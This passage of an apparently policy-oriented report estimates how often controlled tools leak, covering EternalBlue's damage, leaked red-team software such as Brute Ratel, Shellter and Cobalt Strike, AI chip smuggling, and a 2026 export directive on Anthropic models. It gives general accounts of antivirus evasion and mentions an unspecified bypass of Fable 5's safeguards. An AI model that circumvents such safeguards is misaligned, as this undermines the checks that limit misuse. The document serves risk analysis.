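WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the publication. It encrypted files and demanded a few hundred dollars in bitcoin to restore them. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In England the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and forced the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government put the cost to the service at £92 million. The attack slowed sharply on the first day because a British researcher,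 Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that worked as an off switch.

Cyence, which models cyber losses, estimated WannaCry's total damage at $4 billion, and other estimates went as high as $8 billion. The attackers collected roughly $140,000 in ransom, so at the lower estimate they caused more than $25,000 of damage for every dollar they received. A leaked tool can therefore do far more harm than a thief's earnings from it would suggest.

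NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the publication. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that most Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

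EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya also copied passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including ones with Microsoft's patch installed. Russia would probably have attacked Ukraine that summer with another tool if the Shadow Brokers had published nothing. The $14 billion total for the two attacks is therefore better read as damage that EternalBlue contributed to. Even a tenth of that total would far exceed any financial loss yet attributed to Williams or Schulte.

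### The cases compared

The table measures detection lag from the first known theft. For Williams it lists two lags, one to the first warning and one to his confession, because Trenchant knew it had a leak ten months before anyone identified him.

| Case | Role | Motive | Detection lag | How the leak was found | Harm downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Senior manager at a supplier | Money | 2.5 years to the warning; 3.3 years to the confession | FBI learned that a foreign broker had the code | At least one unauthorised buyer; victims unknown |
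| Schulte | CIA software developer | Grievance, according to prosecutors | 10.5 months | WikiLeaks published the files | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the CIA; little known reuse |
| Martin | Contractor | Apparently hoarding | About 20 years | Tip from Kaspersky | None established |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps three years | The group announced it | Contributed to about $14 billion of damage |
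| Coruna | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google caught customers using it | Espionage and cryptocurrency theft; total unknown |

The lag between theft and discovery depended heavily on what the thief did with the material. It was shortest for Schulte because his files went to a publisher. It was much longer for Williams, who sold quietly, and longest for Martin, who apparently shared nothing.

The motives also differ too much for any one warning sign to cover them. Schulte's managers knew about his grievance and had already cut back his access, but the technical response was incomplete. Williams, by contrast, was highly paid and newly promoted. Limits on copying to portable drives and independent checks of the logs would have hindered both men, whatever their motives.

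EternalBlue caused far more known downstream damage than any of the other four cases. Its effects depended on a flaw in hundreds of millions of computers, its ability to spread without human help, and its publication to everyone at once. Its publishers could not recall it, whereas a developer can close a stolen AI account. With only five cases, the average harm depends mostly on whether EternalBlue is included.

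These cases also cannot give a leak rate, because they are all known failures and nobody has published a count of the people who had similar access and leaked nothing. WikiLeaks claimed that the CIA's hacking division had more than 5,000 registered users at the end of 2016. If that number had been constant for ten years, one known thief would imply a rate of 20 per million person-years, at least 25 times the rate for clearance holders in general. But this calculation uses a division chosen because it had a thief. Including similar units in other agencies and companies that had none would lower the rate, though counting undiscovered thefts would raise it.

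## Do sellers of attack software keep it with approved customers?

Sellers of attack software screen their customers, but criminals have still obtained at least three well-known products: Brute Ratel, Shellter Elite and Cobalt Strike. One approved customer leaked its copy within weeks of buying it. In another case, the developer blamed a customer's disgruntled employee for the leak. Attackers also reportedly set up fake companies to pass his checks.

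Sales of these three products are the closest commercial precedent for verified access tiers. Their makers are private companies that decide which other private companies may have a tool that works equally well for attack and defence, and OpenAI and Anthropic now make the same kind of decision. Trenchant, the company whose exploits Peter Williams stole, is less comparable because it supplied only a few allied governments.

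### Why companies pay for imitation attacks

Even a bank with security software on every computer may not know whether its staff would notice a competent intruder. To find out, it can hire a red team to break in. The team first gets a small program onto one of the bank's computers, for example by tricking an employee into opening an attachment. The program contacts a server that the team controls and waits for commands. The team then uses the program to explore the network and try to reach other machines, and the bank learns at which step, if any, its staff notice.

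Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel provide the hidden program and the control server. Shellter wraps another program so that it goes unrecognised by antivirus software and by endpoint detection and response, newer products that watch a computer for suspicious behaviour. Security companies keep writing rules to detect red teams' tools, and Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* explains that red teams buy the wrapper to avoid rewriting those tools each time. Criminals want it for the same reason.

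Reputable sellers refuse customers in some countries, investigate the organisations that apply and set licence terms, according to Elastic. The checks for Brute Ratel were fairly light, and Anthropic asks more of an unknown testing firm. NetSec.News reports that a buyer had to show a business email address, pass a check of their work history and pay $2,500 for a one-year licence. A gang that collects $1 million from one victim could buy 400 of these licences.

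### Brute Ratel's fake customers and real ones

Chetan Nayak released Brute Ratel in December 2020, and by 2022 criminals were using it. There are two accounts of how they first got licences. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, relayed reports that some attackers had created fake American firms to pass the licence check. Nayak said a disgruntled employee at one of his customers had leaked a licence.

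Both accounts may be true, but they reveal different weaknesses. A fake firm has to get past the seller's vetting, whereas a disloyal employee can work for a firm that deserved approval. Nayak had some reason to prefer the disloyal-employee explanation, because it does not imply that his vetting failed. The fake-company account is second-hand, and it is unclear how many such firms there were.

The security company SOCRadar noted that Nayak could revoke a licence once he knew that someone was misusing it. But on 13 September 2022, someone uploaded a valid copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs and lets paying subscribers download them. According to the SANS Institute, a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the licence check, so anyone who had the altered copy could run it without a licence.

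The copy spread through Russian- and English-language criminal forums. On 28 September Nayak accused MDSec, a British security company, of leaking it. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) called the accusation "unfounded and disproven", so the source of the copy has not been established.

Software of this kind runs on the buyer's own computer, and the licence check is part of the program, so anyone with enough skill can remove the check. Someone who takes over an account for a restricted AI model gets no copy of the model, and so has no comparable check to remove.

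### Shellter Elite's 26 months

Shellter has a better record. Its maker, the Shellter Project, confirmed a leak in July 2025 but said its "rigorous vetting process" had prevented any such incident since February 2023 (The Hacker News, 2025). The first known malicious file made with the leaked copy dates from 27 April 2025, so strict licensing had apparently prevented leaks for about 26 months.

That figure is the time without a *known* leak. The Shellter Project learned of this leak from another company's blog post, so it could have missed earlier ones.

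| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | The Shellter Project releases Shellter Elite 11.0 |
| 27 April | Criminals make the earliest known malicious file with it |
| 16 May | A user of X posts a screenshot of the product on sale at a criminal forum |
| 18 June | Elastic notices suspicious activity |
| 2 July | Elastic publishes its findings |
| 4 July | The Shellter Project says a recent customer leaked its copy |

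Elastic found good evidence that all the malicious files came from one licence. Every file that Shellter produces contains the expiry date of the user's licence. The five samples that Elastic listed had the same expiry time, 17 April 2026 at 19:17:24, matching to a fraction of a second. Elastic thought the Shellter Project might generate a separate time for each licence. If so, several criminal campaigns had used a single leaked copy.

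The expiry date also suggests that the copy leaked quickly. If the licence lasted exactly one year, the customer bought it on 17 April 2025, the day after the release, and criminals were using it ten days later. That speed would be consistent with a front company that bought the software to pass it on, a thief already inside an honest customer's network, or an employee with a buyer waiting. The Shellter Project identified the customer with the help of Elastic's samples, but in its quoted statements it does not name the company or explain how the copy leaked.

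The criminals used Shellter to hide infostealers, the same type of malware that supplies the market in stolen AI logins. Some posed as brands such as Udemy and Skillshare and emailed YouTube creators about sponsorship. Others advertised cheats for video games. Elastic found that different people had submitted one of the infected files for analysis 126 times, so it had spread widely, but this count doesn't measure how many computers it infected.

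The licence's expiry date somewhat limited the damage. Shellter's code checks the date at 28 points and skips its main functions once the licence expires. Unless somebody removed those checks, files made with the leaked copy should have stopped working properly in April 2026, almost a year after the first such file appeared.

### Who should have warned whom?

The Shellter Project was angry that Elastic had published without warning it first. It said Elastic had known for several months and had chosen "publicity over public safety". In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*, the company also said it had been about to release a version that was better at avoiding detection. Only an unrelated delay kept the leaking customer from receiving it.

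The claim about several months seems to be wrong. Elastic's post described campaigns that began in late April, but the company told CSO Online (*Discovery of compromised Shellter security tool raises disclosure debate*) that it got those dates in June from data inside the files. It first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published two weeks later.

Robert Beggs, who runs a Canadian incident-response firm and uses Shellter, told CSO Online that Elastic owed Shellter's makers nothing. He argued that Elastic had every reason to publicise a success because it sells software meant to detect tools like Shellter. Beggs is probably right about industry custom. Still, a private message in June would have taken Elastic little effort and let the Shellter Project cut off the customer sooner.

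The leak had lasted at least 66 days before Elastic published, and the Shellter Project had not detected it. The offer on the criminal forum had been visible for almost seven weeks of that time. Unlike the Shellter Project, an AI developer can see the requests that approved users send, but it too may depend on outsiders to learn that someone is offering access for sale.

### Did the crackdown on Cobalt Strike work?

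Cobalt Strike has the longest record of abuse. In 2021 criminals used a cracked copy in a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Microsoft reports that they controlled more than 80 per cent of the service's computer systems by the time they demanded money. Microsoft also reports that criminals used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years.

Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, could not delete copies from criminals' computers. In 2023 it joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, in trying to shut down the servers that the copies need. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced the campaign that April. An American court order let the three organisations notify internet providers and national response teams, which then helped take the servers offline,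 as The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* explains.

In July 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a police operation that reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them, or 86 per cent. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 web domains.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed daily. Outsiders cannot reproduce it from Fortra's announcement, which gives neither the starting number nor the counting method. Fortra also has an interest in reporting good news about its own product.

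Other data support a decline but not that precise figure. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) tracked the control servers of many attack tools. Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of those servers in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributed the drop partly to adding more tools to its count, and saw only a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike itself. Fortra's figure could still be right, because Recorded Future counts servers used in legitimate tests as well as in crimes, and most of the fall in cracked copies could have come before 2025.

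The number of Cobalt Strike servers then fell more steeply, dropping 68 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) from Spamhaus, which tracks servers used to control infected computers. Servers of all kinds fell by 30 per cent over the same period, so part of this decline was general. Servers for Sliver, a rival tool, rose by 58 per cent, which put it first in the report's ranking.

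Sliver is free and open source, so criminals can get it without stealing it or setting up a fake company. Some probably switched to it when Cobalt Strike became harder to use, though we can't tell how many from the server counts. The crackdown may well have reduced abuse of Cobalt Strike more than it reduced attacks overall.

### Incident responders who ran ransomware attacks

Sellers who check a buyer's profession can still approve an attacker, because some people paid to stop attacks also carry them out. In 2023, three men who did such work attacked American companies. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, helping organisations that had been hacked. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked at another firm, DigitalMint, where they negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims.

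They used BlackCat, whose developers maintained the ransomware and a website for extorting victims, while affiliates chose the targets and broke in. The three agreed to give the developers 20 per cent of any ransom, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Of the five companies they attacked, one, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million in bitcoin. An equal split of their 80 per cent would have given each man about $320,000. The other four companies paid nothing, CyberScoop reports. The attacks also led to the leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

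Prosecutors charged Goldberg and Martin in 2025, and both pleaded guilty that December to conspiring to interfere with commerce by extortion. A judge sentenced each to four years in prison at the end of April 2026. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

Martino pleaded guilty to the same charge on 14 April 2026 and received 70 months in July. While negotiating for five of his employer's clients, he had also sold BlackCat's operators confidential information about the clients' negotiating positions, which helped the gang demand more. The authorities seized $10 million in assets from him, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. That is about 30 times what he would have received from an equal split of the one ransom the three men collected, so he probably made most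 of his money by selling clients' information.

DigitalMint denies knowing about any of this. It hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, which suggests that an employer may learn little about someone it recruits from its own industry.

People with these jobs would be strong candidates for several cyber tiers. OpenAI lists incident response among the uses for Daybreak Blue, and Anthropic lists it among those for Defense Access. Neither an identity check nor a physical security key would have revealed that Goldberg was attacking companies.

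The case shows that some vetted professionals will commit serious crimes for money, though it is hard to tell how many would. It is not evidence of a leaked tool, because the three men rented their ransomware from criminals. If 100,000 Americans had comparable jobs in 2023, three offenders would be a rate of 30 per million that year, roughly 40 to 70 times the rate of known espionage among clearance holders. But the 100,000 is an assumption, and choosing a year because it contains a known case exaggerates the rate.

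### Can anyone calculate a leak rate per customer?

The calculation is the same as for espionage, with known leaks in place of known offenders and approved customers in place of clearance holders. It lacks one input, the average number of approved customers for each product over the period in which the leaks occurred. Nayak and the Shellter Project must know how many licences they sold, so they could do the calculation for their own products. Without their figures, the best approach is to assume several customer counts and see how much the result changes.

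The count for Shellter is one leak in 26 months. For Brute Ratel, the count over the 21 months between its release and the September 2022 upload depends on what is considered a leak. The lowest reasonable count is one, the licence that Nayak said an employee had leaked. The count rises to four if it also includes the uploaded copy, assuming that came from a different customer, and two fake firms, the fewest that the plural "firms" allows.

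| Assumed average number of customers | Shellter, one leak | Brute Ratel, one leak | Brute Ratel, four leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46% a year | 0.57% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 300 | 0.15% a year | 0.19% a year | 0.76% a year |
| 1,000 | 0.05% a year | 0.06% a year | 0.23% a year |

On these assumptions, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 44 approved customers leak the product each year. The real uncertainty is wider, because a single event is weak evidence of an underlying rate. With 300 customers, Shellter's one leak is statistically compatible with any rate from 0.004 to 0.86 per cent a year. As with the stolen government tools, undiscovered leaks would raise the estimates, and similar products that have never leaked would lower them.

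Such a calculation is not possible for Cobalt Strike because criminals can copy one cracked version without limit. Even an exact count of unauthorised copies would not show how many customers had leaked theirs.

These rates are also per organisation, and an organisation may have one user or fifty. The rates for clearance holders are per person, so the two can't be properly compared without knowing how many people at each customer had access to the software.

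The number of leaks per product is more certain because it doesn't depend on knowing how many customers each seller had. Shellter had one known leak in a little over two years. Brute Ratel had at least one leak, and probably more, in less than two years. For a software seller, the first leak can do most of the damage, since any number of criminals may use a cracked copy for years. An AI developer can close a leaked account but then has to find and close the next one, so the yearly rate of leaks matters more to it than to a software seller.

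## What do export-control cases show about approved buyers?

Export-control cases show that an approved buyer can divert goods on a large scale, even when inspectors check the goods after the sale. In the largest AI chip case, prosecutors say that smugglers sent the real servers to China and then set up thousands of imitations for inspectors to count. Governments have approved foreign buyers of sensitive goods for decades and publish some inspection results. Those results do not show what share of approved buyers cheat, because officials mainly inspect the buyers they already consider risky.

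### How a licence works

An export licence lets a named seller send a specified item to a named end user for a stated use. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and other defence equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Either department can attach conditions, and the restrictions still apply to the item after the sale. If a university in Malaysia buys a controlled American sensor and later wants to resell it to a company in China, it will usually need permission from the US government, even though no American is involved in the resale.

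By then the university has the sensor, so the restriction depends on someone finding out where the sensor goes. The main tool for this is the end-use check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. Specialists search shipping data, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky transactions. An official then visits the buyer, looks for the item and asks how the buyer uses it. Some visits happen before shipment, to check whether the buyer is genuine, but most happen afterwards.

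Commerce gives each check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means the official found signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, staff should add the buyer to an internal watch list so that its future applications get more scrutiny.

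### What the inspectors find

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department rated 27 per cent of the closed cases unfavourable.

The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 29 cases, officials had damaging information about a foreign party or thought it unreliable. In 20 cases, they could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Five cases involved insecure storage. These counts total 118, but 27 per cent of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one problem. Few of these findings prove that goods reached the wrong person.

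The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* reports that Commerce completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the same year, only 54 of them before shipment. It does not break these totals down by rating. The inspector general's audit gives ratings for an earlier and narrower group, the checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

| Programme | Fiscal years | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified |
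|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern (State) | 2025 | More than 350 closed | 27% | Counted as unfavourable |
| Commerce, related to Russia or Belarus | 2022–2023 | 676 | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| Commerce, worldwide | 2025 | 1,840 | Not given | Not given |

The two departments' results are closer than they look, because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, whereas Commerce would normally rate it unverified. Commerce's unfavourable and unverified ratings together come to 20 per cent.

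Approved governments also break the terms of sale. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have misused, passed on or failed to protect American weapons. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the department could not show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting, so that count is a poor guide to the actual number of violations.

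### Why the checks do not give a diversion rate

The State Department compares licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names. In fiscal year 2025 it reviewed 173,514 matches and began roughly one check for every 440 of them. If officials choose well which cases to check, they should find many problems even when nearly all buyers are honest.

The diversion rate for all exports is

D = (s × C) + ((1 − s) × U),

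where s is the share of exports that officials check, C is the diversion rate among those, and U is the rate among the rest. For China and Hong Kong, s is tiny. Commerce selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports for a check after shipment between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is about one in 14,600. If every one of those checks had uncovered a diversion, they would have added less than 0.01 percentage points to D. The overall rate therefore depends almost entirely on U, which nobody has measured.

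Random checks could measure what share of approved buyers divert goods. If officials visited 300 randomly chosen buyers and found no diversion, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent, by the same rule that gave an upper limit for pathogen thefts. This assumes that a visit would reveal diversion, which it may not if the buyer has prepared for the visit.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of Blue Lantern cases with unfavourable results fell from more than 40 per cent in fiscal year 2019 to more than a third in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2025. This may be because buyers became more honest or because officials became worse at picking suspicious ones. Some regions also have too few checks for their figures to mean much. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 17 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of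 the checks begun in 2025.

The inspector general found that Commerce's specialists chose cases inconsistently. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the official guide to priorities. A senior official compared the manual search through millions of records to "finding a needle in a haystack".

Commerce also failed to act on some of what it found. Of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, 23 never took place, and managers learned this only from the auditors. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In the Russia and Belarus group, specialists never put 15 of the 94 unverified buyers on the watch list, and they added another only after 706 days. Commerce agreed to improve its procedures but objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. They are,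 but a company that refuses an inspection and faces no consequence for nearly two years has little reason to cooperate next time.

### How Nvidia servers reached China

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The biggest prosecution so far concerns servers that Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds around Nvidia chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme, which began around October 2023 according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

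The customers were in China, so the group needed a front company that could place orders without raising suspicion. Prosecutors say Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, directed executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in court papers) to order the servers.

Super Micro's compliance team had to approve the orders, and the group allegedly gave it false documents and messages naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro then shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Up to that point, the shipments looked like an ordinary sale to an approved customer.

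A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, where brokers had buyers waiting. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth was diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They say most of the rest went there too, but give no figure for it. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted, which is more than prosecutors allege.

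To account for the missing servers, the group allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses, where Super Micro carried out an audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment.

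Gregory Allen, a technology-policy researcher, told the House science committee that an investigation by The Information had found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. A serial number is useful evidence only if the inspector can tell that it belongs to the machine in front of them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

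If the charges are right, Super Micro's customer checks failed partly because two senior people at the company were helping the customer pass them through deception. An AI developer would have the same problem if one of its salespeople coached an applicant for a restricted tier, and stricter questions would not help much because the salesperson could supply the answers.

### Operation Gatekeeper

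In a second case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, the smugglers bought their chips inside the United States, so the supplier was making a domestic sale. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

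The Wire China traced one of the payments through court documents. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hsu's company, Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. The two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions. A supplier that looked only at Hsu's company would have seen an American buyer paying a normal deposit. The origin of the money was more revealing, because Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

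Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for a made-up brand, "Sandkyan", according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). Others falsified the shipping papers and hid who would receive the goods. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

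### How many chips were smuggled?

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips, but it thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

There were too few confirmed cases to add up, so CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy chips in bulk from the makers, and re-export some of them. CNAS set a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, using reported cases where possible. A computer then repeatedly drew a value from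 each range and calculated the total, which produced a spread of possible totals.

Customer vetting could miss the cloud-company route because the front company has real data centres and perhaps real clients. A visitor would find a functioning business, but the company can keep enough chips to look genuine and divert the rest.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extended the estimate through 2025. Its median estimate was smuggled computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, it estimated about 169,000 actual chips, close to the CNAS figure. The agreement only modestly supports either number, because Epoch used part of CNAS's model.

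The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central assumption was that about a quarter is detected, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Known allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China.

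Epoch's median estimate is that about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power has been diverted, and its full range is about 1 to 7 per cent. This is a very rough diversion rate for computing power as a whole. It is not the share of buyers who cheat, because two companies account for almost 90 per cent of the total in Epoch's table of diversion cases: the alleged front company in the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider.

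The Megaspeed evidence is weaker. Bloomberg's reporting indicated that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it took inventory. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Even so, a few large buyers may matter more than all the small smugglers combined.

Smugglers also had an open market in China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. CNAS found 132 listings for them on three Chinese marketplaces. AI accounts are also resold openly in China, because buyers and sellers have little to fear from their own authorities.

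### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processor

Some diverted items are made to order. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes advanced chips to its customers' designs. American rules have in effect barred it from making them for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, since 2020.

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo had looked like an ordinary customer, and it denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

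Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips to the design Sophgo ordered, and that most had probably reached Huawei. If so, Huawei got more chips through this one misjudged customer than CNAS thought smugglers had taken into China in all of 2024, although Huawei's chips were less powerful than Nvidia's best.

A check of Sophgo's ownership would probably not have exposed the problem, because no public evidence shows that Huawei owned the company. In September 2025, Commerce issued a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then paused it (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). That rule would cover a subsidiary but not an independent company that agreed to order on Huawei's behalf. TSMC's best evidence was the order itself. TSMC had the design and knew the quantity, so it could have asked why a company of Sophgo's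 size needed so many advanced AI chips.

An AI developer might learn less from a customer's requests. A security firm that works for many clients has good reasons to examine unfamiliar software, so its requests may not reveal that one of those clients is barred.

### Buyers approved in advance

The Validated End-User programme is the closest equivalent in export law to a verified access tier. Since 2007 it has let the US Commerce Department approve a foreign company once, so suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. Officials from several departments review the company's record and decide which items it may receive and at which sites. In return, the company agrees to keep records and allow inspections.

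There appears to be no public case of a validated company diverting goods it received under the programme, but two concerns raised in 2008 make that less reassuring. Congress's auditors warned that the United States had no agreement with China on how to inspect validated companies there. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, argued that some of the first five validated companies had links to China's military industry.

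One of those five was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, citing evidence of its dealings with the Chinese military industry. Within 13 years, the government had come to see a company it once trusted as a security risk, whether because the company changed, American policy changed, or officials learned more. The listing does not prove that SMIC misused anything it had received as a validated buyer.

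In 2025 the US Commerce Department revoked the approvals of foreign-owned chip factories in China, including those of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Its Bureau of Industry and Security called the old arrangement a loophole and said that licences would let it control the factories' capacity and level of technology. The bureau did not accuse the companies of diversion, and they had presumably complied with the terms of their approvals, which the government no longer considered acceptable.

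The programme's apparently clean record may be largely due to how its members were chosen. A multinational with a chip factory worth billions of dollars has much to lose, and it cannot move the factory to avoid an inspection. A small security-testing firm applying for an AI access tier has far fewer assets at stake.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This was the first known use of export law to restrict access to a particular AI model. The order followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

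The letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, compliance could also extend to automated tools that send a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

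A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. For four days, some approved organisations could use the less restricted model while the public could not use the safer one. This makes some sense if officials trusted the partners more than the safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commerce withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

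*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. That regulation fits the fear of Chinese access, but the directive also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the regulation to impose a worldwide requirement.

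### Is remote access an export?

The main legal dispute is whether anything leaves the country when a foreign user sends a request to a model on an American server. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on the server, and the user receives only an answer.

Earlier Commerce Department opinions support the view that access alone is not an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if the user received no controlled technology or source code. Companies still rely on those opinions, which remain on the department's website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

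Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad, because American rules generally allow such rentals. A Chinese company may therefore be able to legally rent a chip that it could not legally buy.

The government has a stronger case for controlling a model's outputs. If a user abroad asks for a working exploit and gets one, code has crossed the border. Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, which would explain why the letter applied to Anthropic's staff. But this reasoning supports controls on particular outputs, and it is harder to see how it justifies requiring a licence when a Canadian asks Fable 5 to edit a letter.

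The law also defines controlled technology by what it helps someone develop, produce or use. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. The firm thinks the directive could be read narrowly, as an attempt to control dangerous cyber outputs, or broadly, as a claim over AI services in general.

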